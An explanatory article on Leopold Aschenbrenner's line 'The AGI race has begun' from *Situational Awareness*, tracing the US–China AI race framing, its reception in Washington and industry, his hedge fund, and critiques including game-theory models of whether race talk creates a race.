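# "The AGI race has begun": Leopold Aschenbrenner's sentence and the US–China race framing

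## What the sentence says and the argument it introduces

"The AGI race has begun" is a sentence from the introduction to *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The sentence has come to stand for the view that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the United States must win. This view is an example of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one side will win and the other lose. Critics worry that the framing is a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that it is false at first but becomes true because people act on it. The sentence, the framing and the competition itself need separate treatment because two countries can, for example, compete hard over computer chips without either government trying to build AGI.

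AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, similarly defines it as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Aschenbrenner's practical test is whether an AI could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he complains that others use the word for a really good chatbot. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and he expects it to follow AGI within a few years at most, perhaps within one.

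Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, according to Gizmodo, but the reason is disputed. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the company accused him of leaking information. Transformer reported his account in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said that a document he had shared contained nothing sensitive, and that OpenAI told him it had fired him for taking security concerns to the board. The dispute has some bearing on the essay series he released on June 4, 2024, which treats poor security at American labs as China's best chance of catching up.

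### The passage

The essay opens with "You can see the future first in San Francisco," although readers often take "The AGI race has begun" for its first line. In the next paragraph, Aschenbrenner writes that within a year, talk in the city has moved from $10 billion computing clusters (the banks of linked chips on which companies train AI models) to $100 billion clusters and then to trillion-dollar ones. He describes companies scrambling for power contracts and voltage transformers, and American business preparing to spend trillions. Every place he names is American, including the shale fields of Pennsylvania and the solar farms of Nevada.

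"The AGI race has begun" opens the third paragraph. It comes straight after the scramble for power contracts, so it reads most naturally as a remark about companies, above all the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The next sentence, "We are building machines that can think and reason," is also about the builders. Aschenbrenner then predicts that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade, that national security forces will become active, and that "The Project," his name for a government AGI program, will begin. China appears only in the paragraph's last sentence, where he writes that "if we're lucky, we'll be in an all-out race with the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), and if we're unlucky, "an all-out war."

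Aschenbrenner's paragraph starts with firms and ends with countries, and the meaning of "we" shifts from the AI researchers in San Francisco who are building machines to the United States, which may end up racing the CCP. The tense also changes, from a race that "has begun" to an all-out race with China that lies ahead. He presents that second race as the good outcome because the alternative is war. A milder race between the two countries could already have been under way, but he doesn't claim that here.

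The wording varies slightly between versions. In the PDF dated June 6, 2024, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2025/26 the machines "will outpace college graduates." The website has "many college graduates," which is a weaker claim. The sentence about the race is the same in both.

Later chapters use "race" in both senses, sometimes within a few lines. Aschenbrenner describes the race to AGI as one "to mobilize America's industrial might," and he expects several players with giant clusters to take part. He also writes that the United States has "an advantage in the AGI race," which can only mean a race between countries. He compares China to Google in late 2022, when OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Google looked far behind but had not yet made a serious effort. The comparison implies that China had not yet made one either, and he repeatedly writes about what will happen "if and when" the CCP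 wakes up to AGI. By his own account, then, companies were already racing in June 2024, and he was still only forecasting a full race between governments.

### The case for a healthy lead

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on three trends. The computing power that goes into the largest models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms add about as much again. The third trend, which he calls "unhobbling," is the removal of limitations that keep a model a chatbot when it could be an agent that uses tools and works alone for weeks. He expects these trends to produce, by the end of 2027, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), which he likens to a preschooler becoming a smart high schooler. After another jump of that size, AI could do AI research.

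To estimate how much research AI could do, Aschenbrenner calculates that tens of millions of chips would generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour, based on 2024 prices for model output. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match roughly 200 million people, or 100 million if the labs kept half the chips for experiments. Aschenbrenner thinks a workforce of that size could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He calls the result an intelligence explosion, but grants that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow it. He says his error bars are very large and that this sequence is only the single most likely scenario.

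Aschenbrenner makes the case for winning in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, starting with military power. He says billions of automated scientists and engineers could get through a century of military technology in less than a decade. His example of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, when, by his estimate, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, dug in and at least equal in numbers to the coalition's. In a ground war of 100 hours, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

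The analogy has a gap, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China does. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this and answers that superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent too, using better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. This is the most speculative step in the chapter, and much of his argument depends on it. He also has to assume the robotics and industrial boom needed to turn a year's lead in software into such weapons, since the Gulf War shows only what a decades-long lead in weapons can do once an army has them in the field.

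The kind of lead Aschenbrenner describes is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, meaning a level of superiority sufficient for "complete world domination." *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who argue for racing typically avoid the term. Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage," but he also expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance" over those who lack it, which means much the same thing.

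Aschenbrenner next argues that China could catch up. He concedes that in mid-2024 Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American labs, but he expects that to change once the CCP takes notice. He sees two methods China could use, separately or together: "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms."

On building, he argues that China can already make chips on a 7-nanometer process, the generation used for Nvidia's A100, and that Huawei's Ascend 910B is only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent on performance per dollar. Even that gap overstates the handicap, because making the logic chip accounts for under 5% of the price of an Nvidia processor, so much higher manufacturing costs in China would raise the cost of a whole data center far less than proportionally. He leaves open how many such chips China could make. He expects electricity to be the tighter limit. A trillion-dollar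 cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner worries more about theft. He expects American labs to develop better algorithms, giving them an advantage equivalent to a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and then to lose that advantage because a spy could learn the key ideas in an hour's conversation. His evidence includes the indictment of a Chinese national at Google, who allegedly got AI files past the company's security by pasting them into Apple's Notes app and exporting them as PDFs. The theft of a finished model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, would be even worse, because a thief who took the weights of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion without having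 trained anything. Aschenbrenner wrote that unless the labs changed course, they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

Aschenbrenner's case for why a Chinese victory would matter rests partly on a claim about dictatorship in general. He argues that past dictators fell to coups and revolts, and that an army and police force of obedient robots would rule out both. He insists that his worry is not simply that "our values are better." He says he does not know what the right values are and wants institutions that can correct their mistakes. He also says he does not know the CCP's intentions, so he argues from its record of detaining Uyghurs en masse, suppressing Hong Kong and threatening Taiwan.

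Aschenbrenner's argument about safety sets him apart from an ordinary hawk. He thinks that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and that whoever builds them may have to pause in the middle of the intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months. He therefore wants a "healthy lead" over China, large enough that the leader can use some of it for safety. By his reasoning, a country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be well in front, while a country only two months ahead would have no margin and would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of the other side.

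The reasoning is coherent, but a lead only gives the leader the opportunity to slow down, and the leader may not take it. A government that has heard for years that a few months could decide the balance of power may be reluctant to give up six months of its lead, since the fear that justified building the lead would also be a reason to keep it.

Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope for a safety treaty in which both countries agree to slow down. He reasons that if both governments believed in AGI enough to fear it, they would also believe that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each would have a strong motive to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that secretly building a few more would have gained little. When technology is changing fast, or when the parties have disarmed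 almost completely, he argues, a secret crash program can give one side a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up their own superintelligence projects. He models the deal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Atoms for Peace program. The timing is a problem because China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a rival that, on his own premises, was about to become able to destroy its nuclear forces. He acknowledges that incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" in this period, and hopes that the offer would head off a last-ditch attack. That would depend on how far Beijing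 believed the offer, which he says little about in the chapter.

### The Project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner therefore predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid, then within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects a similarly sudden change over AI, with frightening demonstrations and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs persuading the government that it needs a new Manhattan Project.

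Aschenbrenner mainly imagines the government working with the leading labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though outright nationalization is possible. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that only a government could protect the weights from Chinese intelligence, and that competing private labs would struggle to agree on when to give up some of their lead. He also thinks no chief executive should personally command what he considers the most powerful weapon ever built.

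Aschenbrenner describes his main claim, that The Project is coming whether anyone likes it or not, as "not normative, but descriptive." But in the same chapter he writes that "we will need the government" to win the race, and that of the available options The Project is "the only sane one." The chapter therefore both predicts The Project and recommends it, and it is hard to accept the prediction without being nudged toward the recommendation.

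### Washington before June 2024

Aschenbrenner credits the US government with one early move, the export controls that limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He calls them "incredibly prescient." The controls were twenty months old when he wrote, and the race framing predates them.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an account by critics of the framing, traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and said that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security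 Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared for China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

The Biden administration introduced its sweeping controls in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Transformer attributes them partly to a belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Drawing on reporting by WIRED, it traces much of the work to a small circle of officials that included Jason Matheny, a former researcher on existential risk. It is hard to tell from this secondhand account how much AGI influenced the original decision, since Transformer also reports that key officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out. By the end of Biden's term, the priority was clear. Axios reporters who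 spoke privately with senior officials in January 2025 found that every conversation came back to China and keeping it from reaching AGI first.

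## Who repeated the sentence, who adopted the framing and who mocked it

A few people repeated Aschenbrenner's sentence, and many more praised or attacked his essay as a whole. Companies and officials also spoke of a race with China in terms much like his, but this is weak evidence of his influence because Washington had worried about losing an AI race to China since 2017.

### The essay's first readers

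The sentence spread mostly as part of its paragraph. In June 2024, users of online forums about AI safety pasted the essay's introduction, including the sentence, into their posts for discussion. NAB Amplify, a website for broadcasting professionals, singled out the sentence just after joking that "Aschenbrenner is here to save us before it's too late." That seems to be about the closest anyone came to parodying the exact words. The same article said Aschenbrenner was behind "an AGI startup," though he had founded an investment firm. In 2026 The Free Press opened an article with the lines that follow the sentence, starting at "we are building machines that can think and reason."

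Axios listed ten takeaways from the essay in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, and the sentence was not among them. Two concerned national rivalry: the warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party, and the claim that superintelligence would be America's most important defense project. Axios called the essay a useful synthesis of what people were saying at the top of Silicon Valley. It also warned that much of the essay was speculation, that most experts did not expect AGI to grow out of existing chatbots, and that Aschenbrenner, as an AI investor, was "not a disinterested party."

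Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more enthusiastic. He had spent two years at OpenAI, overlapping with Aschenbrenner, and on his blog he called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read." He told Fortune that his first reaction had been "Oh man, another one," but that after reading it he felt some general or national security official would decide it required action. Fortune reported that policymakers, security officials, founders and investors passed the essay around. It also drew interest, though not necessarily agreement, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Aschenbrenner for four hours, and from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), which hosted a conversation with him about it in September.

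Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, praised the essay on social media. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a Substack reply published within days of her post, accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but rejected his policy toward China. It argued that AGI might not be controllable and that cooperating with China would serve American interests much better than trying to beat it. Aschenbrenner also thinks control is an unsolved problem, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a lead over China would give the United States time to solve it.

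Many readers who knew the field found little new in the essay. A longtime specialist in AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. A former OpenAI researcher said that some of the details might be wrong but the timing was perfect, because powerful people already wanted to hear that the United States had to beat China. If that is right, the essay could be very popular without changing many minds. His influence is also hard to trace, since anyone who talked to the labs could have picked up the same ideas there.

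Some AI safety researchers agreed with most of Aschenbrenner's predictions and were glad to see them reach a wider audience. Others felt betrayed because he came from their own circles and, as they saw it, had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune, "They basically think he sold out."

Outside those circles, some readers objected to the tone as much as to the forecasts. A reader who reposted Aschenbrenner's chapter summaries on a personal consulting site introduced them as "a form of American propaganda." The reader agreed with several points and thought some of the predictions might come true, but did not necessarily want them to, and asked whether corporations or the US military should have this sort of power. IridiumEagle, in *Situational Blindness*, made fun of Aschenbrenner's "barely contained breathless enthusiasm"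 and of the way he lets readers in on secrets known only to an elect few. The joke targets a passage two paragraphs after the sentence about the race, where Aschenbrenner writes that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming and that he is one of them, which makes disagreement look like ignorance whether or not he is right.

In August 2024, Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027 and warned that selling national security officials on existential stakes that might be false was dangerous. Three months later, a body that advises Congress recommended a government program to build AGI.

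### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The top recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, published in November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI.

The Commission's recommendation closely resembles The Project, which Aschenbrenner had predicted five months earlier. The resemblance alone can't show that the Commission got the idea from him, because Altman had spoken of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017 and Americans have long invoked the Manhattan Project when they want a large, urgent government effort. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project largely for security and caution, whereas the Commission recommended racing, with no plan for controlling what the program built.

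Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," but the report gives almost no support for this. In 793 pages and 344 endnotes, it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report does discuss China's wish to lead the world in AI, but a country could do that by selling more AI products than anyone else, without trying to build a machine that matches people at everything.

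The report's definition of AGI is also confused. It describes systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A program could meet the first standard but fall far short of the second, so Congress would not know what it was paying for. The report also refers to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody who knew the technology well had checked the draft, though they have no bearing on what China was doing.

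A lack of evidence in one report doesn't prove that China was not racing, since a secret program might leave few public traces and governments' announcements are a poor guide to their private intentions. But Helberg stated as fact that China was racing, and his commission asked Congress to act on a scale that normally calls for evidence. American officials have overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, defense officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, and the warning helped justify a huge military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

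Helberg later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration. Transformer lists him among officials with close ties to the technology industry, as an adviser to Alex Karp. Karp runs Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries, and has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will.

### Lobbying with the race

Companies were already using the race to argue against regulation in 2024, when California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI." Aschenbrenner shared the fear but wanted the state to take charge of the most advanced AI work, a far heavier intervention than a testing requirement.

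Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the framing differently in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a group of allied countries should build powerful AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming democracies. Those that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. This looks a lot like Aschenbrenner's plan, published the same year in *Situational Awareness*, to offer China a deal once America is sure to win. But Transformer notes that Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a research institute that advises the US government.

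In January 2025, the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code beneath the text linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. The company had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022 and stood to gain from government spending on AI. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States three to one.

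The administration then asked for comments on its planned AI policy. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every policy proposal. OpenAI argued that competition with China justified building data centers faster, using more AI in government and relaxing copyright limits on training data. The company contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI." The race is a better argument for more electricity than for a copyright exemption, which AI companies would want even without competition from China.

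The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race." The plan's first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up construction, and getting agencies, especially the Defense Department, to buy AI faster. It also discourages states from regulating AI.

The race in the plan differs somewhat from the one Aschenbrenner had described. Several officials behind the administration's policy did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." That is a contest for market share with no set end, in which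 a lead of a few months would not let anyone dominate the world.

The two versions of the race can lead to opposite policies. Keeping advanced chips away from China, as Aschenbrenner wanted, makes sense if the first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. But if the aim is for the world to depend on American technology, selling chips to China can serve it. Sacks argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than pushing China to make its own, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the export controls "misguided."

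The administration did not follow the most distinctive parts of Aschenbrenner's argument. It showed little interest in his idea of a government takeover of AGI development, and some of its leading figures doubted his forecast. Transformer mentions his essay as one of two widely read statements of the race narrative in 2024, but does not trace Wang's advertisement, OpenAI's submission or the Action Plan to it. Wang and OpenAI had been making the case for years and had their own commercial reasons for doing so.

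Aaronson told Fortune in 2025 that Aschenbrenner's essay had reached Washington just as people who wanted to speed up AI were gaining power, among them Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen and Michael Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive who had become a senior Trump adviser. Aschenbrenner may not believe that America should accelerate at any cost, Aaronson said, but "his essay will be used by people who do." Such readers could adopt Aschenbrenner's call for a healthy lead and ignore the caution that the lead was meant to allow. Aaronson was predicting how people would use the essay, not claiming that Aschenbrenner wrote the policy, and the Action Plan would probably have read much the same without the essay.

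The lobbying continued after the plan came out. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the race. The group's chief executive attacked state AI laws, saying they gave China a chance to surge ahead.

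A year later, Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) described Aschenbrenner's essay as "a foundational text" of Silicon Valley's consensus on China. Its evidence is that Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta agree with the essay's view of the rivalry. Zuckerberg wrote that month that obstacles to data centers and energy projects threatened America's lead over China. But he had told the Senate in 2018, when Aschenbrenner was a teenager, that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. It is more plausible that the essay gave an existing consensus its most quotable statement than that it created the consensus.

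### Prophecy and hype

The most sustained mockery came from Lindsay (2025), a scholar of military technology. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, he compared talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world, with a godlike machine, a faithful few and a robot apocalypse for everyone else. He counted Aschenbrenner's "popular essay" among the prophecies because it imagined that AGI would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage and could overthrow the US government. He suggested that much of this talk is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the speakers aim to persuade and don't care whether what they say is true.

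Lindsay supports this partly with the principle of explosion, the rule of logic that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a statement P is both true and false. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true. Lindsay thinks that writers on AGI contradict themselves and can therefore conclude whatever they want. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, who write both that AI will become a key determinant of order in the world and that it is a destabilizing force.

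This works better as a joke than as an argument. Nuclear weapons have both shaped the international order and endangered it, so the two claims are compatible. A contradiction in Kissinger's book also would not count against Aschenbrenner, who lays out a fairly specific series of events, each of which a critic can dispute.

Lindsay is more persuasive on incentives. Defense contractors and the officials who buy from them benefit when people fear that China will win a race to superintelligence, and AI companies benefit from both the hopes and the fears. He uses the term "securitization" for presenting a problem as a grave security threat to win attention and money, and says that people did the same with cyberwar, playing up catastrophic attacks when the everyday problem was espionage. His argument about incentives would hold even if AGI were close. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030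 or even 2041 at approximately zero, a confidence that is hard to justify for a technology changing this quickly.

### The hedge fund

Aschenbrenner had his own incentive. He launched Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that bets on companies likely to gain from AI, around the time he released the essay. According to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called out of it*, the fund started with about $225 million. Its backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. It bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and data center firms, and bet against industries that AI might leave behind. In the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x."

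Critics accuse Aschenbrenner of profiting from the fear he spreads. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that many people accept his arguments but disapprove of "stoking the U.S.-China race" or raising money from excitement about AGI. Another said that Aschenbrenner either no longer thought the existential risk from AI was a big deal or was arguably being disingenuous. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, said that a fund the size of his gives AI companies meaningful amounts of capital. That objection is weaker for shares bought on the stock market, where the money usually goes to the previous owner, than for direct investments in private companies.

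Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate, told Fortune that the fund was a "theory of change." Douglas said Aschenbrenner wants the financial world to take him seriously and is telling it, "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is." A spokesperson said almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund.

This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity. People rarely stake nearly everything they own on a forecast they don't believe, and Aschenbrenner had warned OpenAI about foreign spies in an internal memo before he had a fund to promote. But he can be sincere and still have a conflict of interest. Once he had invested, he gained whenever other people came to share his view of AI and spent accordingly, and a national race gives them a strong reason to spend. Readers therefore have reason to check his claims with extra care, but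 not to reject them on that basis.

The fund's results also complicate the idea that it profits from the race. It made money from American spending on AI, so evidence that China was catching up cheaply could hurt it badly. The fund had more than $1.5 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it gained 439%, much of it with borrowed money. In July, AI stocks fell sharply and its banks demanded repayment. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund "nearly blew up." Jacobin blames the fall in AI stocks on a cheap new model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, that beat American models on some tests.

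To pay its lenders, the fund sold most of its publicly traded holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reported that it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. That is consistent with a 439% gain by the end of June followed by a 65% loss, which would turn $100 into about $189. Investors who joined at the end of June had lost about two thirds of their money.

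Estimates of the fund's peak size range from more than $20 billion to $45 billion, perhaps because only some include borrowed money. By November 19, 2026, it managed more than $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, and Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again. An estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic made up about half of the fund. Aschenbrenner's partner, Avital Balwit, was chief of staff to Anthropic's Amodei when Fortune profiled him. Anthropic trains some of the most capable AI models and has lobbied for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so Aschenbrenner now has a large financial interest in one of the companies in the race he described.

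## The charge that talk of a race creates the race

Some critics accuse people who announce a race of helping to start one, a more serious charge than self-interest. The worry is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of a race as a danger separate from any actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that might encourage cooperation. But they thought the story also reflected real changes, including China's ambitious national goals and competition between companies for a small pool of researchers.

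*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), published in Palladium two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, made the charge in full. Werner's main example was Altman, who had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would let Beijing build new cyberweapons and force foreign companies to share user data. She wrote that such rhetoric "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition." Beijing could also read the articles that American companies addressed to Washington.

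Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), he found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI. The "fiction" of his title is mainly the claim that it was. But he did not dismiss the stakes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that a leading country could plausibly, at some point, make its advantage last indefinitely.

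The former effective altruism strategist who criticized the size of Aschenbrenner's fund told Fortune in 2025 that many people in the movement were annoyed with Aschenbrenner for promoting a "race to AGI" that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy." This is an anonymous account of what one community thought, and it includes no evidence about China.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put the charge more cautiously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the race narrative took hold. For this they cite Werner, who reasoned from incentives, without evidence of what Chinese leaders thought of the American talk. If they are right about China, talk of a race had still not created one more than two years after Aschenbrenner's essay.

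### How talk could start a race

The critics describe a feedback loop. Prominent Americans say that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Chinese leaders hear this, fear permanent subjugation, and put more money and people into AI. Americans then cite China's effort as proof that the race was real all along.

Some American writing about AI would alarm a Chinese official who took it seriously, and with good reason. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that Amodei called for "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner described how superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent.

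But alarm would not necessarily lead China to race. Werner points out that if Chinese leaders thought they couldn't catch up, they might try to stop AI development altogether by disrupting the production of advanced chips, much of which takes place in Taiwan. That could be far worse than a race, but it would not be the outcome the speakers had predicted.

Werner's evidence for the loop is mostly about policy. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. This suggests that China responds to US policy, although the fund was its third round of state investment in chips within a decade. These moves are much weaker evidence that China responds to what Americans say. Talk could still matter indirectly, by persuading Washington to adopt policies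 that Beijing then responds to.

Talk can also change what American leaders do. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. American leaders who want to minimize the danger will therefore build. If they put China's chance at 5%, they would hold back. An exaggerated estimate of China's effort could therefore lead America to start a program, which would give China a real reason to respond.

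### A two-country game

Whether talk can start a race depends on what each country stands to gain. Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

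A country that puts the chance of its rival holding back at 80% will hold back too, because it expects 3.2 from doing so and only 2.8 from racing. If talk of a race lowers its estimate to 60%, it will race, because it now expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back. Once the rival sees this, it races too. Each country ends up with 2 when it could have had 4, and neither can do better by stopping alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, because both sides do best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust each other.

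Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than 4p because p can't exceed 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Talk that only changes what the countries expect of each other therefore doesn't change whether they race.

But race talk is often about the payoffs themselves. Someone who says the winner will dominate is saying that racing alone has a higher payoff, and holding back alone a lower one, than people had thought. If Chinese leaders came to value holding back alone at −4 instead of 0 in the first game, they would need to be about 86% sure of American restraint before holding back. If they came to value racing alone at 5, no assurance of American restraint would persuade them to hold back. Talk could therefore turn a stag hunt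 into a prisoner's dilemma, though it would make no difference to leaders who already saw a prisoner's dilemma.

Warnings that AI could escape human control have the opposite effect. If these warnings lowered the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 in the first game, a 50% chance that the rival would hold back would be enough to justify restraint. Aschenbrenner's essay contains both kinds of claim, so its effect on a Chinese reader would depend on which claims the reader believed.

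*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models a race in which two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

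Accelerating while its rival holds back therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, despite the danger they share. If it is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. For restraint to be worthwhile, the chance that the rival also holds back must be at least the gain divided by c. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 3, the required chance is 2/3, as in the first game. If c is 1, even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough.

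Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way, which leaves out the possibility that American talk changes Chinese perceptions. They also consider a longer game in which AGI might arrive in any round. In that game, countries can sustain restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development benefits them more in the meantime than a mutual rush. Forecasts that AGI is only a few years away could therefore encourage a race even without any mention of China.

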